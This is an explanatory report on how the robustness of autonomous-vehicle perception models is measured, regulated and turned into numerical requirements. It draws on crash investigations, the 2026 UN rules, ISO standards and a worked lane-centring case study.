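# Evaluating the robustness of machine-learning perception models in autonomous vehicles

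## What does robustness mean for a vehicle's perception model?

A perception model is the trained software that turns data from a vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of where the lanes run, which objects are near and where each object is. To train it, engineers collect labelled examples of things such as pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The model's behaviour therefore depends on data, whereas classical software follows instructions that engineers write by hand. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) puts this difference near the front of its list of certification problems. Strictly, test results for the model hold only for data like the test data, and on the road, the data constantly differ because of fog, a dirty lens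 or a town whose kerbs look different.

A perception model is robust if it keeps meeting its performance requirement as its inputs vary across a stated range. Nobody can check a team's claim that its model is robust until the team has specified both the requirement and the range.

### From camera frame to brakes and steering

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. In a vehicle, a camera records an image, and the perception model draws a box around each object it detects and assigns it a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. A tracker then links the boxes across frames to give each object a consistent identity, a speed and a direction. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated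 Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls the result the world model, which is typically a list of objects. The planning software works from this list, so it will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it.

For example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. When its radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision. If that is below four seconds, the camera model decides whether the object is a pedestrian. A further check rejects images that do not resemble the training data, and if the detection passes, the system brakes at full power. The team's hazard analysis identified two ways this can go wrong. The system can miss a pedestrian, which the team rated very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver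 can still brake. It can also brake fully for something that is not a pedestrian. This ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. A team therefore can't make the model safe just by having it report more pedestrians.

Lane centring follows a similar sequence. *Advances in centerline estimation for autonomous lateral control* (2020) describes a system that finds the painted lines, computes the centreline between them, and measures the car's heading and sideways offset relative to that centreline. The steering controller acts on these two measurements. If the software detects a false line, the computed centreline shifts, and even a controller that works correctly steers the car to the wrong position.

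A crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 shows the consequence. A Tesla Model X with its driver assistance engaged was approaching a gore area, the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the car steered left into the gore and hit the barrier at over 70 mph, and the driver died. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the steering error, which it attributed to system limitations, and the distracted driver's failure to respond. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that faded lane paint might have contributed to the error, but this was not established.

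Perception can also fail after detection. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers a crash five days before the Tesla crash, in which an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, but the road was dry and had street lighting. According to Fortune (2019), the radar first observed her about 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then changed the classification several times, and did not predict that her path would cross its own. It identified a bicycle moving into its path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely, as WNYC reported in *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. A test that checked only whether the sensors had registered an object would have counted this as a success.

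### Who is driving, and where

The harm a perception error does depends on who can catch it. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart from SAE International, the engineering society that maintains the usual taxonomy, puts the main division between Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 0 to 2, called driver assistance, the person is driving, even with their feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. Lane centring is Level 1 on its own and Level 2 when combined with adaptive cruise control. At Levels 3 to 5, called automated driving, the person is not driving while the feature is engaged, but at Level 3 must take over on request.

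Emergency braking fits poorly into the levels of driving automation. Borg and colleagues class SMIRK as Level 1, while the chart lists automatic emergency braking under Level 0. The full text of the standard, SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), leaves such systems out of the taxonomy because they intervene only for a moment. Whichever classification is used, SMIRK's designers could count on a driver when they rated a missed pedestrian as controllable, which designers of a Level 4 taxi cannot do.

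The second boundary is the operational design domain (ODD), which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. A robustness claim extends no further than the ODD. The American standards body ANSI (2018) lists geography, traffic, speed and type of road among the limits an ODD can have, and for a camera the weather and light matter at least as much. One feature might be designed for traffic jams on freeways, and another for a single neighbourhood in good weather.

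### Counting hits and misses

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew. According to Hoss and colleagues, a detection commonly counts as a match when the two boxes overlap by at least 50%, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A matched detection is a true positive, a detection that matches no real object is a false positive, and a real object without a detection is a false negative. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model detects.

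Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians and the model outputs five detections. Rank them by confidence and work down the list:

| Rank | What the detection is | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real pedestrian | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 2 | Real pedestrian | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 3 | Ghost | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 4 | Real pedestrian | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
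| 5 | Ghost | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |

Where the engineer sets the confidence threshold decides which row the vehicle lives with. A strict threshold that keeps two detections produces no ghost braking and misses half the pedestrians. Average precision condenses the whole list into one number: take the precision at each row where the model finds a new pedestrian, count zero for any pedestrian it never finds, and average over all the pedestrians. Here that is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve, and many then average again over object classes.)

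None of these scores measures danger. A falsely detected pedestrian on a distant sidewalk lowers precision exactly as much as one in the car's path. *LSM* (2024) gives lane-detection examples in which precision and recall don't reflect the danger. In one, the detected right-hand boundary is wrong for about 10 metres out of 30, enough to send the car onto the sidewalk, yet precision is about 83% and recall about 100%. In another, a small sideways offset reduces precision and recall to roughly zero, although the car would stay safely in its lane. The paper's proposed metric, which has a maximum of 1, gives that case 0.95. A later metric, *EPSM* (2025), also accounts for whether the detected lane intrudes into oncoming traffic and the speed at which a collision there would happen.

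### Why a high average is not enough

Imagine a test set with 10,000 pedestrians, 95% of them in clear weather, and two models with these invented results:

| | Clear (9,500 pedestrians) | Rain, fog, snow (500) | Recall on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | finds 9,310 (98%) | finds 300 (60%) | 96.1% |
| Model B | finds 9,120 (96%) | finds 460 (92%) | 95.8% |

Model A has the higher overall recall but misses 200 pedestrians in bad weather, while Model B misses 40. Even if A had detected nobody in bad weather, its overall recall would still have been 93.1%. This is because overall recall is a weighted sum, *R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, where *R*ᵢ is the recall in condition *i* and *w*ᵢ is that condition's share of the test set. The weights depend on where the test drivers happened to go. In a city where 40% of pedestrians appear in bad weather, A's overall recall would fall to 82.8% and B's to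 94.4%, with no change in either model.

A robustness requirement sets a minimum recall, *R*\*, that a model must reach in every condition of the stated range, whatever the condition's weight (*R*ᵢ ≥ *R*\*). With *R*\* at 90%, Model B passes and Model A fails. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes writing requirements in this form, as a performance figure plus the partial operational domains (defined subsets of the ODD) in which it must hold. *CUBICS* (2026) likewise splits the ODD into situations by weather, lighting and similar dimensions, which also shows which situations have little evidence.

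Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* defines robustness differently, starting from a requirement that sets the largest tolerable change in the model's behaviour for an input disturbance of a given strength. This is convenient to test because it needs only a clean test set and a disturbed copy. But it measures only how much the model's behaviour changes, so a model that finds 70% of pedestrians in clean images and 69% in noisy ones would pass easily despite performing badly on both. A vehicle's perception model therefore has to meet an absolute performance requirement first.

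### How road data depart from training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data the model receives in use. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift according to which probability changes, where *x* is the input, such as an image, and *y* is the correct label.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the right answer for any given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stays the same. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a detector trained on daytime images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving footage, performed much worse on night images. The pixels differ at night, but a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. Weather and ageing hardware, such as a camera that blurs or a mounting that vibrates, have the same effect.

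A label shift changes how often the classes occur, *p*(*y*), while each class looks as it did before. This sounds harmless and is not. Take a model that recognises 95% of pedestrians and mistakes 1% of other objects for pedestrians. Among 10,000 objects on a busy shopping street, half of them people, it produces 4,750 correct detections and 50 ghosts, a precision of 99%. On a country road where only 100 of the 10,000 objects are people, it produces 95 correct detections and 99 ghosts, and precision drops to 49%. The model is the same in both places, but on the country road most of its alarms are false. (Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of an entirely new class as a label shift.)

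Concept shift is a change in *p*(*y*|*x*), the distribution of labels for a given input, while the inputs themselves stay the same. For example, a new edition of a developer's labelling guide might class a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian instead of a cyclist. A model trained on the old labels would then misclassify that person, and the planner might predict the wrong speed and path for them.

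Shifts like these happen even without a launch in a new country. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared road-test data from week to week and found changes in routes (with more U-turns), more frequent cut-ins by large vehicles, and temporary road alterations that slowed the test car.

### Natural change, rare objects and attacks

Weather, light, location and sensor wear cause natural changes in a perception model's inputs. These changes recur and affect many inputs at once. A team can estimate how often they occur and collect or simulate examples of them.

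Rare objects and scenes can cause errors even when the image is sharp, because a model may not have learned everything within its ODD. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, so the developer has promised nothing about it. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it if only a few training images contain it. The model may even fail to learn a common sign because of how its developers tuned the training.

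In a deliberate attack, someone alters the data or the physical scene to make the model fail. An error that random variation would produce once in a million images hardly matters until someone finds it and can reproduce it at will. Worn lane paint and a false line painted by a vandal may cause the same swerve, but testers look for the first by sampling likely conditions and for the second by searching for the worst input an attacker could create. Safety and security standards also distinguish attacks from accidental failures; SOTIF, which covers hazards from insufficient performance, excludes attacks.

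### Testing the model and testing the vehicle

A component test runs the perception model on recorded data and scores its output. The test is easy to repeat whenever the software changes, but it is open-loop, meaning that the model's errors don't affect the next frame as they would in a moving car. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) models the closed loop with three functions. Perception *h* turns the true state of the vehicle into an observation, the controller *g* turns the observation into a command, and the vehicle dynamics *f* turn the command into the next state, which *h* then observes. The vehicle is safe if its state never enters a defined unsafe set. A lane error of 20 centimetres might disappear within a second or carry the car over the line, depending on *g*, *f* and the speed, so a score for *h* alone is not enough to predict the outcome.

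A vehicle test, in simulation or on a track, runs the model in a closed loop with the rest of the vehicle and can reveal such failures, but it covers far fewer conditions, and when it fails, it may be unclear which component caused the failure. Borg and colleagues ran both component and vehicle tests, and included some of the vehicle's requirements in the component test. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten images per second, their model must detect a pedestrian within 80 metres in at least four images. An average over single images would not distinguish scattered misses, which a tracker can fill in, from consecutive misses lasting half a second.

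The team first specifies what the model must achieve, starting from the vehicle's hazards. It then chooses the conditions in which the model must meet that requirement, tests the model and then the vehicle, and judges whether the evidence is sufficient. Finally, it documents the argument in a safety case, a structured claim, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. AMLAS, the University of York method that Borg and colleagues applied, divides much the same work into six stages, with 34 documents and other artefacts. When a model fails, the team goes back to collect more data or revise the requirement, and a new camera, a retrained model or a wider ODD can cast doubt on earlier results. Hodge and colleagues also require the team to keep checking that the requirements still hold in operation after the vehicle is sold, because a logged violation can invalidate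 the safety case.

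## What do regulators and standards ask manufacturers to show?

Regulators increasingly require manufacturers to describe the conditions in which a vehicle will drive and to argue that it is safe across them, but they let manufacturers set the minimum performance, *R*\*. None of the main UN, EU and US rules for automated vehicles or the main international standards sets a minimum recall for pedestrians in rain or a maximum lane error in fog.

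In the EU, a manufacturer must get type approval, which is an authority's approval of a vehicle type, before selling vehicles of that type. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is not legally binding by itself, but a customer can require compliance in a contract, and an authority can accept compliance as evidence.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva usually shortened to WP.29, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, explains that they apply from Level 3 upwards. The pedestrian detector of a driverless taxi therefore falls under them, while lane centring with a supervising driver does not, and neither does an emergency brake like SMIRK. Other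 UN regulations cover driver assistance. (The overview gives Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, as an example, but that regulation covers a Level 3 system. Regulation 171 is the one for cars that steer and keep their distance under a driver's supervision.)

A manufacturer must first run a safety management system, a set of safety processes and responsibilities that starts in development and continues after the vehicles are on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that independent internal and external auditors must check this system periodically. Such an audit can reveal, for instance, that nobody is responsible for retesting a retrained detector, but it doesn't measure how well the detector works.

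The manufacturer has to present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also describe the operational design domain (ODD), including road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, so that an assessor knows the range of conditions a robustness claim covers. The draft that Sidley quotes is much less specific about performance. It requires that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to its driving, but gives no detection rate or distance. Sidley states that the text sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

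The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the authority can demand a demonstration or further tests if it doubts any of it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that added a duty to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. This duty matters for perception because a simulator can reproduce braking accurately and still render fog that looks nothing like real fog in camera images. A manufacturer that documented this limitation could hardly use the simulated fog to support a claim about the detector.

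After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle also stores data about the system's performance. The monitoring and stored data could reveal an unanticipated distribution shift. However, a detector may get worse for months without causing a reportable event if the people it misses are not in the car's path.

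### Two treaties and two dates

WP.29 put the same rules into two treaties. They are UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 Agreement, according to the document tracker GlobalAutoRegs. The EU, Japan and South Korea apply the 1958 Agreement, whose parties recognise one another's approvals. A vehicle approved by one of them can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

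The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 Agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A global technical regulation is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into domestic law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, each party should start its national process after a successful vote. If it concludes that it can't incorporate the text, it must tell WP.29 why.

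The regulation is due to enter into force around 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement on 30 July, and they have six months from that notice to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of that period. The Korea Herald counts 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to stop the regulation, and the vote in June was unanimous. A party can also accept the regulation but announce that it won't apply it from that date. Press reports disagreed about the timing. An official of the responsible working party told the AFP news agency that the rules would take effect in January 2027, while UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected entry into force in "roughly one month", which roughly fits the time before the notice went out.

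As of October 2026, Regulation 185 binds no manufacturer, and the official guidance on interpreting it will probably come after the regulation itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) indicates that the guidance may be adopted in March 2027. At least two rounds of amendments should follow, with final drafts due by January 2029, so a numerical requirement could still be added.

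### The competent and careful driver

The one benchmark in the rules is that an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft wording for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes this as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the comparison. It does not presume that any one approach is better than another. A British proposal of May 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under the same title (2026), mentions two families of approach, one using a reference driver and the other using behaviour.

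The reaction time assumed for the reference driver can determine whether an automated car is required to avoid a particular collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). If the driver reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car travels 13.9 metres before the brakes act and another 13.8 metres while braking, so it stops in time, after about 28 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car needs about 35 metres and can't stop in time. Fixing the reaction time still doesn't give the manufacturer a requirement for the perception model, because a car with stronger brakes can avoid the same collision with a slower detector.

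A behaviour-based approach assesses whether the system drives as a competent person would. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes one way to quantify this, in which expert assessors ride along with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving. A driver counts as competent while keeping the relevant relationships, such as the distance to other vehicles, within acceptable ranges. The paper says that setting acceptance criteria for the large variety of scenarios, and for Europe's different driving cultures, would require such studies on a much larger scale. Until someone does that work, two manufacturers could apply the same benchmark and arrive at different limits.

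### Faults, insufficient performance and attacks

Different industry standards cover different causes of failure. Suppose a driverless taxi doesn't brake for someone at a crossing because a memory chip failed and corrupted the detector's output. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers this case. It requires engineers to rate each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and how well people can control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and higher levels require stricter development and testing. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey that covers automated driving, credits ISO 26262 with encouraging explicit safety cases and a traceable path from each requirement to its tests.

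ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, such as a detector missing a person because low sun washed out the image. It also covers misuse that a designer could have foreseen. The development team looks for triggering conditions, like the low sun in this example, that lead to hazardous behavior. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known, then changes the design to reduce the known hazardous ones and tests widely to discover unknown hazardous ones. The standard requires the team to define an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, but the team must choose the value itself.

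Tampering with a camera's data falls under cybersecurity. ISO/SAE 21434 describes an engineering process in which manufacturers list the threats, rate the damage and feasibility of each attack, set goals, and verify them. In countries that apply it, UN Regulation 155 legally requires manufacturers to have an approved cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment for the vehicle type. Neither document specifies how strong an attack a detector must withstand.

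This division makes it unclear who is responsible for a sticker that hides a pedestrian from the detector. SOTIF excludes it because it is a deliberate attack, but cybersecurity teams usually start with the vehicle's electronics, which the attacker never touches. Unless the manufacturer explicitly assigns this case to someone, each team can reasonably assume that the other is handling it.

### From vehicle requirement to trained model

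Both safety standards either predate the wide use of trained models in cars or cover such models only briefly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds the missing detail on AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, convert into a full standard or withdraw.

Its lifecycle starts with the safety requirements that vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 assigns to the AI system, such as detecting a pedestrian at a crossing early enough for the car to stop. The AI team can't train or test a model directly against such a requirement, so it derives AI safety requirements from it. The team describes the input space, which is the range of inputs the model may receive within the ODD, and translates the vehicle requirement into properties it can measure over that space. These properties include robustness and generalisation,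 meaning performance on inputs that weren't in the training data. For the crossing, the team might specify the required recall at each distance, separately for day and night and for people partly hidden by parked cars.

The team next decides on the type of model, the architecture around it and the data. ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much like an engineered component, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. If the requirement covers people in wheelchairs, the training and test sets both need enough correctly labelled examples of them. The team then trains and tests the model, analyses what its errors have in common, and builds an assurance argument, which becomes part of the vehicle's safety case. Monitoring continues after release.

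The lifecycle has loops, which are probably its most useful feature in practice. If the model misses people under umbrellas in testing, more data might fix the problem. If it doesn't, the vehicle team can assign part of the requirement to the radar or exclude heavy rain from the ODD. The model's limitation then changes the vehicle's design, and the team revises the requirement openly instead of quietly accepting a lower score. ISO/PAS 8800 itself does not specify how much recall is enough.

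The ISO/IEC 24029 series does not set that number, although it covers how to assess the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model most detectors use. The series applies to every industry, so it describes methods and leaves the target values to the user. Part 1 surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A typical property in Part 2 is stability, which holds if the output stays the same over a defined set of inputs. A consistently poor detector can satisfy this property, just as it can satisfy Awadid and Robert's definition.

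UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, is closer to the UN rules. It requires a safety case and lists in detail the topics the case must address, including machine learning. The list makes it harder for a team to overlook a hazard, but the developer again decides the pass mark.

### The EU, the United States and China

The EU has had a type-approval act for automated driving systems since 2022, available on EUR-Lex. Its safety standard is nearly the same as the UN's, requiring an absence of unreasonable risk and a comparison with a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate the UN regulation into its framework soon after adoption.

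Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no numerical threshold and does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes many driving components as high-risk under the Act. However, the Act lists the vehicle type-approval laws in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts products under those laws from most of the Act's provisions, including Article 15. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI safety components. Article 15 can therefore affect cars only through vehicle law that the Commission has yet to write or revise, so the postponement of the high-risk duties in the 2026 amendments changes little for car manufacturers.

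In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no authority approves the vehicles before sale. Those standards don't explicitly address fully driverless systems, as *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) points out. Individual states give permission for testing and deployment. NHTSA has examined how 81 of the federal standards apply to new vehicle designs, especially automated ones, and its *Notice and Request for Comment* invites public comment on that research. The agency also requires companies to report certain crashes, but these reports can provide evidence of a perception failure only after a crash.

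The UN approach fits poorly into this system because federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case is an argument that an assessor has to judge. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the UN text as regulation, despite having voted for it. The text may still influence what American regulators consider credible evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

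China's requirements may become more specific than either. Its industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that add more detailed technical requirements to the UN text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China's delegate told the UN working party much the same in January, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Neither account mentions a threshold for perception.

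### The numbers that do exist

Vehicle rules and standards are full of numbers, and a few of them come close enough to perception to cause confusion.

| Text | What it sets | What the figure applies to |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at the highest integrity level | Random hardware failures that violate a safety goal |
| EU act of 2022 | 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, as an indicative figure | The whole automated driving system in service |
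| UN Regulation 157, original version | No collision with an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h, with the car at up to 60 km/h | The whole vehicle |
| US emergency braking standard, FMVSS 127 | No contact with a pedestrian dummy at set speeds, by day and in darkness | The whole vehicle, with a driver |

The hardware figure can't serve as a target for a trained model, because a processor can run for a hundred million hours without a dangerous fault while the model running on it still misses objects. SMIRK's requirement, for example, allows a failure in one of every hundred half-second image sequences.

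The American braking standard comes closest to a robustness requirement. To pass, a car must avoid contact both by day and at night. This has the form *R*ᵢ ≥ *R*\*, applied to the whole vehicle, but the standard covers very few conditions and uses a dummy in place of the variety of real pedestrians. It does not include tests with snow, a scratched lens or a person carrying a large box.

The EU's figure of one death in ten million hours covers all conditions combined. It is only indicative, so a manufacturer may justify another measure. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would take about 2.7 years to accumulate ten million hours. To derive a minimum recall for the pedestrian detector from this figure, the manufacturer has to know how often people step into the path of its cars, how often the tracker or another sensor makes up for a missed detection, and how often a collision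 at the resulting speed is fatal.

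## How is a numerical requirement derived from a vehicle hazard?

A manufacturer that sets its own minimum recall must justify the number, usually starting from a hazard of the whole vehicle, such as drifting out of the lane. Engineers divide the tolerable risk of that hazard among the vehicle's parts. They work out how large an error each part may make and for how long, then turn the result into scores that a model developer can measure. This last step is the weakest, and according to *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, authors rarely discuss it in a way that traces back to the safety of the system. *The Missing Link* (2022) describes the same gap in safety cases, which set requirements for the vehicle without an argument connecting them to the perception component's performance.

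In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to derive numerical requirements from a vehicle hazard for one function, lane centring on a US highway. They leave the full derivations to later work but give enough numbers for a reader to check the main steps.

### From leaving the lane to an error in metres

The car in the case study is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. A tracker between the lane-detection model and the steering controller estimates the car's sideways offset from the lane centre. The hazard is an unintended lane departure or a collision. The top requirement is therefore that the car stays inside the safe drivable area in all ODD conditions, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

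The team passes two requirements down to perception:

- The error in the estimated offset may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is just under half of the vehicle's budget.
- When the camera finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.

The team later equates the 0.94 seconds with 94 frames, which implies a camera rate of 100 frames per second. At that rate, the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

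The distance limit is easy to justify. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.7-metre lane has (3.7 − 1.8) / 2 = 0.95 metres of free space on each side. If the controller follows an estimate that is wrong by 0.66 metres, the car still has 0.29 metres left.

The time limit is harder to defend. The requirement does not limit the size of an error that lasts 1.43 seconds or less. At this speed, a heading error of 1.2 degrees moves the car 0.95 metres sideways in that time, which uses up the whole margin. A second, shorter time limit for larger errors would fix this. A model could also be wrong for 143 frames, right for one and wrong for another 143 without violating the requirement. Limiting the total time in error over several seconds would rule that out.

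### What the requirement has to state

Shahbeigi and colleagues first write the lane detector's requirement in EARS, a common template for requirements in plain English. The requirement is that when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output the detected lane positions to the tracker. It sets no limit on position error, so a detector that outputs every line a metre from its true position would comply. It also doesn't specify how often the detector has to succeed or who judges whether a faded line is "visible".

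Engineers could fix this in ordinary software by specifying the correct output for every input. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) rules this out for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning, because nobody can list every possible road image with its correct answer. The requirement must instead state a tolerable error rate and everything needed to interpret it. The York template has seven slots for this, plus the words "shall" and "not exceed". In this example, the context, condition and confidence are invented, and the other values come from the perception requirement above.

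| Slot | What it fixes | Lane-centring example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement holds | Motorway, dry, daylight |
| Condition | What must be true at that moment | Both markings of the car's lane are present |
| Metric | The quantity to measure | Sideways error of the estimated offset |
| Acceptance criterion | The limit on that quantity | 0.66 m |
| Input window | The frames over which the limit applies | More than 143 in a row |
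| Failure probability | How often the model may break the limit | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | How certain the team must be of all this | 90% |

An ordinary accuracy target has no input window, but engineers had asked for one before. One of the formal requirements in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) is that localisation errors "should not be too large for too long".

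The York team extended FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into formal logic, and described the original as designed for deterministic components. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (December 2025) has since added probabilities to FRET and applied them to an aircraft perception system. One resulting requirement is that during automatic take-off, the system must detect a runway intrusion at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. Formalizing the requirement removes ambiguity from its wording, but engineers still have to determine the 0.99 threshold themselves.

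### From the component to the model

A model developer can't train towards a failure rate per hour, so the York team translates the component's requirements again, into scores on a labelled dataset. A model can miss a marking, report one that doesn't exist, or place a real one too far from the car or too close to it. The team considers every error except placing a marking too far away to be among the most safety-critical, because these errors can make the car move sideways. It also adds a 30-centimetre threshold to keep road debris and fragments of worn paint from counting as lanes.

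The team then arrives at four limits for the model:

- accuracy of at least 0.889
- recall above 0.910
- precision above 0.995
- a mean squared error below "0.66 m" for the lines that the model does detect

These apply in one partial operational domain (POD), and the team covers the rest of the ODD by attaching performance limits to further PODs.

The last limit contains a mistake. It applies the 0.66-metre distance limit from the perception requirement to a squared error, which is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 m² allows a typical error of √0.66, or 0.81 metres. A model that shifts both lines 0.81 metres to the left in every image would pass, and the car would follow a centreline that is off by more than the intended 0.66 metres. The squared equivalent of 0.66 metres is 0.44 m².

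The accuracy limit of 0.889 has no effect, because a model with recall of 0.910 and precision of 0.995 already has an accuracy of at least 0.905. But the team links this limit to the hazard most explicitly, by calculating how likely the model is to be wrong for 143 frames in a row.

### Where the per-frame limit comes from

Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish systematic failures from others. A systematic failure, such as one that always occurs on a certain kind of road surface, is certain to persist, so no probability target can make it acceptable and the developers have to eliminate it. Other failures may persist because consecutive images resemble each other. For these, the team assumes that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. The cumulative probability over 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which limits the failure probability per frame to 0.027.

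The paper prints the inputs and the result without the steps between them. The following reconstruction is therefore not the York team's own, but it reproduces the figure. Let *p* be the probability that the first frame is wrong. The second is then wrong with probability 1.05*p*, the third with 1.05²*p*, and so on. For all 143 to be wrong, multiply:

*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* = *p*¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

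Solving for *p* gives 0.0270, which matches. But every factor in this product should be a probability, and after 74 steps of growth the factors exceed 1, with the last reaching 27.5. If the factors stop growing at 1, the limit becomes 0.24, about nine times as high. If the frames are independent, the factors don't grow at all and the limit is 0.86. A model that is wrong in 86% of frames would then satisfy the risk budget, because 143 independent errors in a row are so unlikely.

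The result also hardly depends on the hazard. The model's limit can formally be traced to the safety target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but a risk budget ten times as large only moves the limit from 0.0270 to 0.0274. The growth factor determines nearly everything, and it is an assumption for which the paper offers no measurements. Lowering it from 1.05 to 1.04 raises the limit to 0.053, and raising it to 1.06 lowers the limit to 0.014.

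(The insensitivity also conceals a question about units. The perception requirement is per hour, and an hour contains about 2,500 stretches of 143 frames. If each stretch may fail with a probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the hourly figure is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, some 300 times the perception budget. If 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is itself an hourly allowance, each stretch gets a 2,500th of it, and the per-frame limit falls only to 0.0255.)

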